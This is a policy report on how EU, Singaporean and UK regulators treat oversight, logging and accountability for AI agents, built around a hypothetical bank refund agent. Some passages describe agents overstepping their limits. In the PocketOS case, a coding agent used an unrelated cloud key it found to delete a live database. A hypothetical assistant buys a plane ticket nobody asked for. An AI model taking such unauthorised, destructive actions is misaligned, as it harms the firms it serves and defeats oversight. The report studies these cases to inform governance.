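# Human oversight, auditability and accountability requirements for AI agents across the supply chain

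## AI agents, their supply chain and the authorities that supervise them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions through tools, with limited human involvement. Unlike a chatbot that only tells a customer how refunds work, an agent with access to the payment system can pay the refund. Companies now use agents to write software, run business processes and handle personal errands. Public authorities have to decide who should oversee these systems, what records the systems should produce and who is accountable when one causes harm.

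Here, a supervisor is a public authority that sets or enforces requirements, such as a financial regulator, a data protection authority, or a market surveillance authority, which checks that products on sale comply with the law. An overseer is the person who watches, approves, corrects or stops a particular agent, and works in a different organisation from the supervisor.

### How an agent works

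Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained to continue text. On its own, the model can only produce text. The firm that builds the agent wraps the model in ordinary software, which supplies a goal, instructions and a list of tools. A tool is a function that the software can run, for example to search a database, send an email or make a payment.

The model then works in a loop. At each step, it receives the goal and a record of everything so far, and outputs the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the record, which the model uses to choose the next action. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or the software reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

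A bank might use an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a hotel charged her card twice. The model first outputs a request to look up her recent transactions. The software fetches them, and they include two identical charges. The model then outputs a request for the bank's refund rules, another for the hotel's earlier disputes, and finally an instruction to pay 140 euros into her account.

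In this example, the model does not interact with the payment system directly. It produces a request, which other software carries out. Between the request and its execution, a firm can refuse the payment, hold it for a person's consent or record what happened. Much of what a supervisor can usefully require therefore concerns this intermediate step rather than the model.

An agent can also hand work to other agents. The refund agent might pass a suspicious claim to a fraud-checking agent, which runs its own loop and sends back a verdict. The refund agent doesn't receive the steps behind the verdict unless someone has designed the system to share them. The fraud-checking agent may also belong to another firm.

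The loop makes agents flexible but hard to predict. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that employees wanted. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked, and offered to deliver products in person. With better models and a second agent acting as "CEO", the results in Anthropic's offices improved greatly. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system then lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Today's models are much more capable, so the losses are a poor guide to current performance. The experiment is still relevant to supervisors because good results in one office did not carry over to the next.

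### Four roles, and often fewer firms

Four firms developed, set up or use the bank's refund agent. The model developer trained the underlying model. The agent provider, a software firm, built the agent on that model and sells it under its own name. An integrator configured the agent for the bank and connected it to the bank's payment system and customer records. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own activities. The agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 400 (4%) concern more than 200 euros.

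One firm can hold several of these roles. A company that trains a model and sells a coding agent built on it is both model developer and agent provider. A bank whose engineers build an agent on a freely downloadable model and connect it to the bank's accounts is agent provider, integrator and deployer. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, distinguishes three roles (the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system and the deployer). It has no separate category for the integrator, whose duties therefore depend on what it does to the system.

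Model developers generally have more technical expertise and resources, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, while agent providers and deployers know more about where and how the agent will work. A developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines its model with particular tools in a particular setting. The developer of the refund agent's model may never have heard of the bank, and the bank has probably never seen the test results that show how easily a customer can persuade the model to make a payment.

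### Oversight, auditability and accountability

Human oversight means arrangements that let people understand, correct and stop what an agent does. Auditability means leaving enough reliable evidence for an outsider to reconstruct and judge what was done. Accountability means that an identified person or firm must explain an action and bear its consequences.

A firm can have human oversight, auditability or accountability without the other two. Suppose a bank's refund agent pays 900 euros to a fraudster. An overseer who could stop the agent might have prevented the payment, but if the bank kept no record of the agent's steps, nobody can find out why it happened. If the bank kept full records but had no overseer, it can explain the loss but will probably suffer another like it. Even with both, the bank, the integrator and the software firm can spend a year disputing whose mistake it was.

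The term "oversight" covers two different things, which *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) calls control and oversight. Control is operational and takes effect before or during an action to prevent a failure. Examples are a payment system that rejects every refund above a fixed sum and a clerk whose consent the agent needs. Oversight, in this narrower sense, either takes place after the event or belongs to policy and governance. It detects failures, repairs them, or gives firms reasons to avoid future ones. It includes appeals, accident reports, liability for damage, and reading through a sample of yesterday's refunds.

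Research on company boards made this distinction earlier. Manheim and Homewood draw on a 2017 review by Cullen and Brennan, who found that writers used "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably. Cullen and Brennan defined control as the capacity to start, limit or end an action, and oversight as watching what others do without doing it oneself.

Some oversight is meant to be preventive. An alarm that flags an odd pattern of refunds, for example, prevents nothing unless the person who receives it can halt the payments. Manheim and Homewood therefore conclude that preventive oversight always depends on control. A supervisor who reads that a bank "monitors its agent continuously" should ask what the monitoring staff can switch off.

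The line between oversight and control depends partly on how the system is described. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. The inspector oversees the system from outside if the system is the line alone, but is a control inside it if the system includes the inspector. Manheim and Homewood accept this and emphasise documentation. The firm should state which risk each measure addresses, when it takes effect, what it depends on and how it can fail. Stating only that there is a human in the loop does not meet that standard, because a person whose job is to approve a result the computer has already fixed adds only "a veneer of human oversight".

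Control and oversight after the event each work only under certain conditions. Control requires someone to define in advance what the agent may do, or to judge each case in time. Nobody can write a full list of permitted actions when the agent's possible actions are open-ended. Oversight after the event works only if people can detect failures and, where the aim is to put things right, undo them. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transfer, but it cannot recall a customer's data once the agent has emailed them to a stranger. These conditions vary from action to action, so a single agent may need control over some of its tools and only later review of others.

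Legislators have not adopted this vocabulary. The AI Act's article on human oversight covers monitoring a system and the power to override or halt it, and halting it counts as control under Manheim and Homewood's definition. In legal texts, "human oversight" therefore usually means both oversight and control. Accountability is separate from both, and in Manheim and Homewood's account, oversight can support it but cannot guarantee it.

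### What agents change for a supervisor

Speed is the most obvious change. A refund agent that makes ten thousand decisions a day makes one every 8.6 seconds around the clock, and that is slow for software. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people can effectively watch agents that act faster than any human, particularly where several agents and their helpers interact.

The number of steps also matters, because an early misreading affects every step after it. As an illustration, if a refund takes five steps and the agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, about 99.5% of refunds come out right. At the bank's volume, that leaves about 50 wrong decisions a day.

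Dividing the work among several firms creates what Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many-hands problem": responsibility, control and knowledge are so dispersed that no participant sees the whole risk or answers for it. When the refund agent pays the wrong person, the cause may be a weakness in the model, a badly worded instruction from the software firm, a permission that the integrator set too wide, or all three. The evidence is spread across three or four companies' computers.

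Finally, an agent can change after a supervisor or a customer has approved it. The developer may replace the model with a newer version, the software firm may rewrite the instructions, the integrator may add a tool for closing accounts, and the bank may raise the agent's payment limit. These changes may not look like a new product. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and a fairly stable level of risk afterwards. They concede that earlier technologies also fit this assumption poorly. But an agent's risk depends so heavily on its tools, permissions and surroundings that a single change of settings can leave a judgment from the point of sale out of date.

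Agents make one part of oversight easier because every tool call passes through software that can record it, while a clerk's reasoning does not.

In a draft of June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, tried to extend the rules for staff to agents by recommending that financial institutions treat AI as "synthetic employees". The FSB removed this recommendation from the final guidance in October, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), and instead told firms to recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

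### Who enforces the AI Act, and from when

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its main duties, including human oversight and logging, apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning those in categories the Act lists. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but by no means all are high-risk.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services. For systems covered by EU product safety law, either as products or as safety components, the date is now 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. The European Commission had wanted to tie the start date to the readiness of those standards, but Parliament and Council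 insisted on fixed dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

A high-risk system already on the market before the duties apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Providers change agents all the time, so how widely the exemption applies to agents will depend largely on whether authorities treat a new underlying model or a new tool as a significant design change.

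The delay did not affect other parts of the Act. The bans on certain practices and the duties of general-purpose model developers already apply, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out. But until December 2027 at the earliest, a supervisor who wants human oversight of a bank's agent has to rely on other law, such as financial regulation or data protection.

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The July amendments enlarged the AI Office's role, giving it exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. It also has exclusive competence over AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. The rule on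 shared providers has exceptions, including systems tied to regulated products and certain systems that financial institutions provide. Cuatrecasas describes this last exception as covering systems "used by" financial institutions, but the European Union's text says "provided by". The difference matters for a bank that buys its agent from another company, because the bank uses the agent but does not provide it.

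In the refund example, the model and the agent come from unrelated firms, so the AI Office supervises the model developer, and national authorities supervise the software firm and the bank. If the model developer had also provided the agent, the AI Office would supervise it in both roles. National authorities would still supervise the bank, because the Office's competence covers a deployer only when the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. Which authority supervises the agent's provider therefore depends on corporate structure, even if the agent is identical.

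Within its remit, the AI Office can demand information, inspect business premises, and order a firm to give access to its system, explain it and keep data. It can make a firm's commitments legally binding and impose fines. To compel cooperation, it can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover per day. A national authority that suspects an infringement within the Office's remit can ask it to step in, and the Office must announce within four months whether it will.

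It is doubtful that the Office has the staff for this. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units, only some of which deal with enforcement. They report base pay of $52,000 to $109,000 for its senior technical posts, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute, a comparable public body. The July amendments add a duty to give the Office adequate resources but do not specify an amount.

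Outside the AI Act, the main texts on agents are guidance. The Financial Stability Board's work creates no legal obligations, according to a notice at the front of the June draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'* (Hodge, 2026) describes the twelve practices in the final version as ones that institutions "should consider". A national supervisor can still use such a text as a measure of what a careful firm would do, and can write parts of it into binding rules.

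| Instrument | Issuer | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union | Yes; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Statements on AI agents | UK regulators, each for its own field | Not in themselves; the existing laws they explain do |
| Framework for agentic AI | Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | No |
| Sound practices for AI adoption | Financial Stability Board | No |
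| Joint guidance on agentic AI | Six government cyber security agencies | No |

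## Deciding which agents need which requirements

An agent that sorts a bank's incoming mail does not need the same safeguards as one that scores mortgage applicants, and checking both equally closely would waste the supervisor's staff time. The supervisor can base requirements on what an agent is used for, its autonomy (how much it does without a person), or the actions it can take.

These approaches can rank the same agents in opposite orders. Suppose the bank with the refund agent also has a credit-scoring agent. When a loan officer names an applicant, the agent collects the applicant's income and payment history from several of the bank's systems and returns a score. The officer then decides whether to lend. The EU AI Act classes this agent as high-risk, even though it cannot move money. The Act's high-risk category probably excludes the refund agent, which pays out money throughout the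 day.

### Requirements based on use

The argument for basing requirements on an agent's use is that harm depends largely on what people do with it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that most agents share one basic design. Yet an agent that screens job applications carries all the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, while one that summarises meeting notes carries only transparency duties.

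Article 6 of the Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first covers systems that are products under listed EU safety laws, or safety components of such products, if an outside body must assess the product before sale, as is the case for many medical devices. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses named within each area count.

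For a bank, the most relevant entry covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, not companies, or to establish their credit score. It excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

A provider can exempt a system that falls within a listed use if the system does no more than one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
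- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or economic situation. The credit-scoring agent profiles people, so it is high-risk however small its part in the loan decision. It would fall outside the list if the bank's provider had built it only to score companies, or only for loans the Commission regards as non-essential, such as travel loans.

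These details come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The guidelines will not be binding, even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation stayed open until 23 July, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* reports that the Commission has set no formal timeline but plans to adopt the guidelines before the high-risk rules take effect.

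### Why the refund agent may fall outside the list

The refund agent decides whether a charge was wrong and how much to pay back. It does not evaluate creditworthiness, which the European Commission defines as estimating whether someone can or will repay a debt. The draft lists payment services among the essential private services, but a system is not high-risk just because it is used for payment services.

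The draft has no example of a bank refund, but it has two similar ones: a system that handles complaints after a loan decision, and a system that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid and how much to pay. The Commission places both outside the high-risk uses, provided the complaints system does not itself evaluate creditworthiness. Nannini and colleagues similarly treat customer service agents that process refunds as high-risk only if the agents are integrated into credit or insurance decisions. They also list transparency and data protection duties for these agents.

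A small change could bring the refund agent under the requirements for agents that evaluate creditworthiness. It would be evaluating creditworthiness if, for example, the bank let it advance money during a dispute after estimating whether the customer could repay if the claim failed. The requirements could also apply if the credit-scoring agent began to use the refund agent's verdicts on customers.

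The deployer's identity also matters. An agent that decides on repayments of public benefits for a welfare office would be high-risk, because granting and reclaiming such benefits is a listed use. A system that only flags suspicious benefit applications for a case handler would also be high-risk, because the exception for fraud detection applies only to the credit entry. None of these classifications depends on how much money an agent moves.

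### Broad marketing and human reviewers

Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider assesses whether the system is high-risk before selling it or putting it into service.

Many agents can do almost anything that their tools permit. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents such an agent as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Suppose the software firm advertises its refund agent as "an assistant for every decision in retail banking" and demonstrates it on loan applications. Forbidding credit scoring in the terms of service would not be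 enough, because the firm would have to exclude that use clearly in its contracts, advertisements, instructions and documentation. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) comments that this may be hard to do, since many general-purpose providers mention recruitment or public sector decisions in their marketing.

Without this rule, a provider could profit from high-risk customers while disclaiming high-risk uses in the small print. However, a provider could challenge the rule's legal basis in court by arguing that the Commission has blurred two separate concepts. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose, but the draft uses foreseeability to widen the intended purpose itself.

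Adding a human reviewer does not remove a system's high-risk status either. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer does not change the system's purpose. Human oversight is also one of the duties that follow from high-risk status, so if adding a reviewer ended that status, it would end the legal duty to make the review effective.

Human involvement can still help a provider show that the system itself does very little. The draft contrasts two chatbots that help officials with benefit applications. In both cases, an official takes the final decision. A chatbot that looks up facts such as the applicant's age, which the official has to review, can be exempt. The other chatbot answers legal questions about the particular applicant's eligibility and is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision.

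### Several agents assessed as one system

Under the draft, agents that work together count as one high-risk system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision in a listed use. The bank therefore cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing credit scoring among an agent that gathers documents, another that calculates indicators and a third that writes a recommendation. The document-gathering agent might be exempt on its own, but not as part of this group. A function that is genuinely separable and does not influence the decision, such as booking the applicant's appointment, can be left out of the high-risk system.

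One paragraph of the draft goes further and withholds the exemptions from any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition that the combined system must serve a high-risk purpose. The paragraph also refers back to the wrong paragraph, so the omission may be a drafting error. Read literally, it would deny an exemption to a translation tool merely because an agent calls it, although the Commission treats translation of benefit applications as exempt elsewhere in the draft.

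### Requirements based on autonomy

The argument for basing requirements on an agent's autonomy is that other safeguards matter more when people have fewer chances to catch mistakes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) notes that graded scales of autonomy also have a regulatory precedent in the levels of driving automation for cars. The framework, which classifies agents that organisations build for internal use, sets stricter controls for more autonomous agents.

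There is no agreed scale for agents' autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), researchers measure autonomy by how well the agent performs, by the role it plays or by the role left to the user. The scale in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the agent's role. This discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the UK's competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications regulators, does not state policy. The scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes the user's role.

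| Level | DRCF: the agent's role | Feng and colleagues: the user's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool: does only what someone asks in the moment | Operator: plans and directs, with help on demand |
| 2 | Assistant: plans a few steps but leaves execution to a person | Collaborator: shares the work and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Operator: completes a limited workflow once authorised | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
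| 4 | Collaborator: starts and coordinates work, with approval for high-impact decisions | Approver: consents to consequential actions and resolves obstacles |
| 5 | Autonomous actor: decides and manages resources with little help | Observer: can only watch or switch the agent off |

The DRCF cites Feng and colleagues, but their terms do not match. An "operator" is a fairly independent agent on the DRCF's scale, but a person in full charge on Feng and colleagues' scale. A rule for "operator-level agents" would therefore need to specify which scale it uses.

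The scales also measure different things. As the DRCF's levels rise, the agent gains memory, tools and initiative along with independence. In March 2026 the DRCF called its top two levels largely theoretical, but newer agents have already made that description out of date. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability. In their example, an agent with only a calculator can run all day unsupervised, while a far more powerful one stops to ask for feedback. This separation is useful to a supervisor because a firm can lower an agent's autonomy by redesigning it, without waiting for a different model.

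Feng and colleagues' scale needs adapting before a supervisor can apply it to a bank. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent. The refund agent's user would then be the customer, who should not approve her own refund. If another agent made the request, the refund agent could be at level 4 with no person involved. A supervisor should replace "user" with "overseer" and require that the overseer be human.

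Suppose the bank requires an overseer's consent for refunds above 200 euros. The refund agent is then at level 4 on the adapted scale, although a person sees only 400 of its 10,000 daily decisions. The credit-scoring agent, which acts only when a loan officer asks, is at level 1. If autonomy alone decided the requirements, the credit-scoring agent would face the lightest ones, even though it influences whether someone can buy a home.

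Neighbouring levels may differ less than they appear to. Feng and colleagues themselves observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky is about as risky as one that needs none.

### Requirements based on actions

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organisations to begin with the risks of an agent's actions, which depend on the actions' scope, whether they can be reversed and how autonomous the agent is. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists other factors from the same framework, including access to sensitive data and links to external systems. Nannini and colleagues similarly hold that the provider's basic task is to make a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

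A supervisor could turn such an inventory into a simple grid and grade each action separately. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The bank can undo it alone | Undoing it needs someone else's cooperation | Nobody can undo it |
| Value at stake | Up to €200 | Above €200 and up to €5,000 | Above €5,000, or a person's access to credit, housing or work |
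| Breadth of access | One customer's records | One system, all customers | Several systems, all customers |
| Speed | A person can check each action before it takes effect | A person can check each action the same day | Hundreds take effect before anyone checks |

Each factor's grade should be considered separately, because a low grade on one does not cancel a high grade on another. Emailing an account statement to the wrong address, for example, costs the bank no money but cannot be undone. Reversibility and value describe the harm from one action, so a high grade on either should require a control before the action takes effect. Breadth and speed affect how far a fault can spread before someone notices, so high grades on these factors call for narrower access, a cap on totals and an alarm.

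The refund agent shows why speed needs its own row. It decides 9,600 small cases a day, or 400 an hour. If a faulty update made it pay every claim in full and nobody noticed for two hours, it could make 800 wrong payments of up to 200 euros each, for a total of up to 160,000 euros.

The credit-scoring agent's tools only read data, so it would be wrongly graded as nearly harmless on the grid if the inventory covered only payments, messages and changed records. The inventory must also include outputs that people rely on. The agent then gets a high grade for value, because its score affects access to credit, and another for breadth, because it reads several systems.

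| Basis | Refund agent | Credit-scoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use, under the AI Act | Probably not high-risk | High-risk |
| Autonomy, DRCF scale | Level 3, operator | Level 2, assistant |
| Autonomy, Feng and colleagues' scale (adapted) | Level 4, approver | Level 1, operator |
| Actions | High for the speed of small refunds | High for the value and breadth of scores |

In the European Union, an agent's use has to come first because the AI Act's requirements depend on it. Use is also the best of the three criteria for identifying decisions that affect people's rights. But a financial supervisor that relied on use alone would miss the refund agent, so it should apply the action grid to decide what to require under its own powers. Autonomy is the weakest basis for deciding which agents to cover, and is more useful afterwards for deciding where a person needs to step in.

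### What goes wrong

Providers have a reason to describe their products narrowly. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider that claims an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. These duties don't apply if the provider describes its product as outside the listed uses, because it then has no exemption to claim. The software firm might therefore sell a credit-scoring agent as a "customer insight assistant" and leave the bank to find out that it can score credit.

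Market surveillance authorities can reassess a system's classification, order the provider to comply and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid its duties, but they have to find the system first. They would learn more by comparing the product description with the agent's tools and the tasks customers actually give it than by reading the description alone.

Agents also gain tools after classification. An integrator that changes the refund agent's purpose by giving it access to overdrafts may legally become its provider. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and working environment, so a new tool could invalidate it and the developer would have to apply again, with a faster procedure for minor changes. The proposal is untested, but a supervisor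 can apply the same principle without certificates by requiring firms to repeat the classification whenever an agent's tools or permissions change. Software can detect these changes automatically.

Some changes do not appear in that list, such as drift in an agent's behaviour while it runs. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift.

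Finally, any threshold gives people a reason to split tasks. A fraudster who knows that the bank's overseer checks refunds above 200 euros can submit five claims for 180 euros each and collect 900 euros without any review. Even without a fraudster, if the payment software holds a 900-euro refund and the agent is instructed to settle complaints quickly, the model may next output five smaller payments. The threshold should therefore apply to the total that all the bank's agents pay a customer over a period, such as 30 days. The Commission's rule on combined systems does not solve this problem, because refunds are not a listed use however many agents handle them. The financial supervisor would have to require the combined limit.

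## Dividing duties among developers, integrators and deployers

A combined limit on refunds protects the bank only if a particular firm has to apply it. The bank could set the amount, the integrator could build the limit into the payment software, and the software firm could have the agent look up a customer's earlier refunds. If the supervisor requires a limit without saying which firm must apply it, each firm can assume that another is doing so.

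*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, illustrates this problem with a hypothetical user outside Japan who asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model developer could have trained a more reliable model. The firm that built the assistant could have made it ask before buying anything. The user could have not given the assistant the power to make purchases, and the airline could have required a person's consent. Each can blame the others, and in the worst case one of them has to answer for a mistake it could not reasonably have prevented.

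Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. They also want society to agree on basic good practice for each party, so that after an accident people can see who failed to follow it. The division of responsibility would depend on the setting. More might fall on the doctor if a hospital uses a diagnostic agent, and more on the company if it sells the agent to patients as an app.

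They divide the work among a model developer, a "system deployer" and a user. The system deployer builds and runs the agent, so in the refund example it would be the software firm, and the bank would be the user. They leave open how firms that share a role, as the software firm and the integrator do, should split its duties.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a real case from April 2026 that also involved several firms. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using a Cursor coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test environment, the agent hit a problem with its credentials, found a key to the company's cloud account in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database. Anthropic could influence how the model responds to obstacles, and Cursor which commands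 need approval. PocketOS could influence where its staff leave keys, and the cloud company what a single key can delete.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides duties in most detail for high-risk systems, so the bank's credit-scoring agent is a better example here than the refund agent. Suppose the same four firms are behind both. Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another firm's general-purpose model, the model and the agent system are regulated separately. The model developer has duties for the model, and the agent provider has duties for the whole system.

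Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model developers to document how they trained and tested their models, and to give that documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. They must also give firms that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties. Developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the models pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

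Article 53 of the EU AI Act entitles only firms that build a general-purpose AI model into a system to the developer's documentation about that model. A bank that uses a software firm's AI agent has no such right, so it depends on what the software firm passes on.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out in more detail how developers can meet these duties. Developers that sign it agree to publish a contact point for firms that build on their models and to answer requests for further information, normally within 14 days. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Code also calls for models with systemic risk to be tested inside larger systems with tools, and gives independent evaluators a key role. Developers of these models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must assess other risks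 only if those risks could significantly affect the EU market or society as a whole. A weakness that lets a persistent customer talk one bank's agent into a 900-euro refund is unlikely to qualify, which leaves firms further down the chain to find it.

The software firm has most of the duties for a high-risk agent. Under Article 16, it must manage the agent's risks, build in logging and human oversight, check compliance before sale and correct faults afterwards. It must also give the bank instructions that explain the agent's purpose, accuracy and limits.

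Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and each firm that supplies tools, services or components for it to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms for these agreements.

Article 25(4) fits the integrator badly. It is written for suppliers that deal with the provider, but the bank hired the integrator, which may have no contract with the software firm. A supervisor should not assume that an Article 25(4) agreement exists merely because all the firms have contracts with the bank.

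As deployer of the credit-scoring agent, the bank has its own duties under Article 26. It must:

- use the agent according to the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the agent, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authority if normal use may pose a risk;
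- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell loan applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them.

A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law, so the financial supervisor largely determines what monitoring involves in practice.

### When a deployer or integrator becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer, integrator or other third party takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

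- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The firms can still divide the duties differently by contract.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The bank would become the provider if it sold the credit-scoring agent to smaller lenders under its own brand. The integrator would also become the provider if it rebuilt the scoring method around data that the software firm had never assessed, or if it set up the refund agent to decide who gets an overdraft.

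A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Adding the same tool may therefore be a substantial modification for one agent and a routine change for another whose provider assessed it in advance. A supervisor should ask the provider for its list of planned changes, because without it the bank and the integrator cannot tell which changes would make them providers.

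Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 25. Such guidelines are hard to write for agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office had published nothing specific on agents, autonomous tool use or changes in behaviour while a system runs as of early 2026.

When another firm becomes the provider of a system, the original provider loses that status but must help its successor. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the 2026 amendments made this duty more specific. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It has no such duty if it "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

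Because of this exception, the software firm has two reasons to exclude credit decisions from the refund agent's permitted uses. A clear and consistent exclusion helps keep the agent out of the high-risk category and frees the firm from having to help a customer that ignores it. A bank that then used the agent for overdrafts would have the provider's full duties but no right under Article 25(2) to the documents it needs to fulfil them. This is fair if the bank knew about the exclusion, but harsher if an integrator changed the settings and nobody at the bank realised what the change meant.

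### Singapore's allocation

According to Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee those agents remain accountable for what the agents do. The January version identifies model developers, system providers, tool providers, deploying organisations and end users. The May update distinguishes firms that offer a platform for building agents from firms that build the finished system.

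IMDA also divides duties within the deploying organisation, a task the AI Act mostly leaves to the deployer. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Security teams set minimum protections and try to break them, while users attend training and report faults.

IMDA describes how the professional services firm PwC Singapore divided duties for three agents that draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, and specialists check every draft before anyone relies on it. The team that built the system watches for changes to the underlying model so that users don't have to, a task that can easily go undone when the model belongs to another company. IMDA gives no results for this arrangement.

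IMDA recommends that contracts with outside suppliers cover security, performance and data protection. If a supplier leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether the agent is worth the risk, look for another product or build its own, or limit what the agent can access. For example, a bank that cannot make a model developer answer questions can still block the agent's access to its payment system.

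### The UK regulators' position

The four UK regulators in the DRCF say that existing law applies to AI agents and that an agent's autonomy does not change an organisation's responsibility for complying with it, according to A&O Shearman's summary of their March 2026 discussion paper. On 30 October they published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing frameworks apply to personal AI agents. On 16 November they wrote to ministers, setting out what they expect of firms bringing these products to market (DRCF, 2026). Both documents concern personal agents, so they are at most indirectly relevant to a bank's internal refund agent.

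On 24 November the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) added its own expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that some products may need authorisation at launch and that others may come within regulation as they develop. The FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions rather than only give information. Technology companies could therefore come under financial regulation (Business Quarter, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, 2026). A software firm that only supplies a bank would probably remain a supplier, but it might need its own authorisation if it offered consumers an agent that moved money between their accounts.

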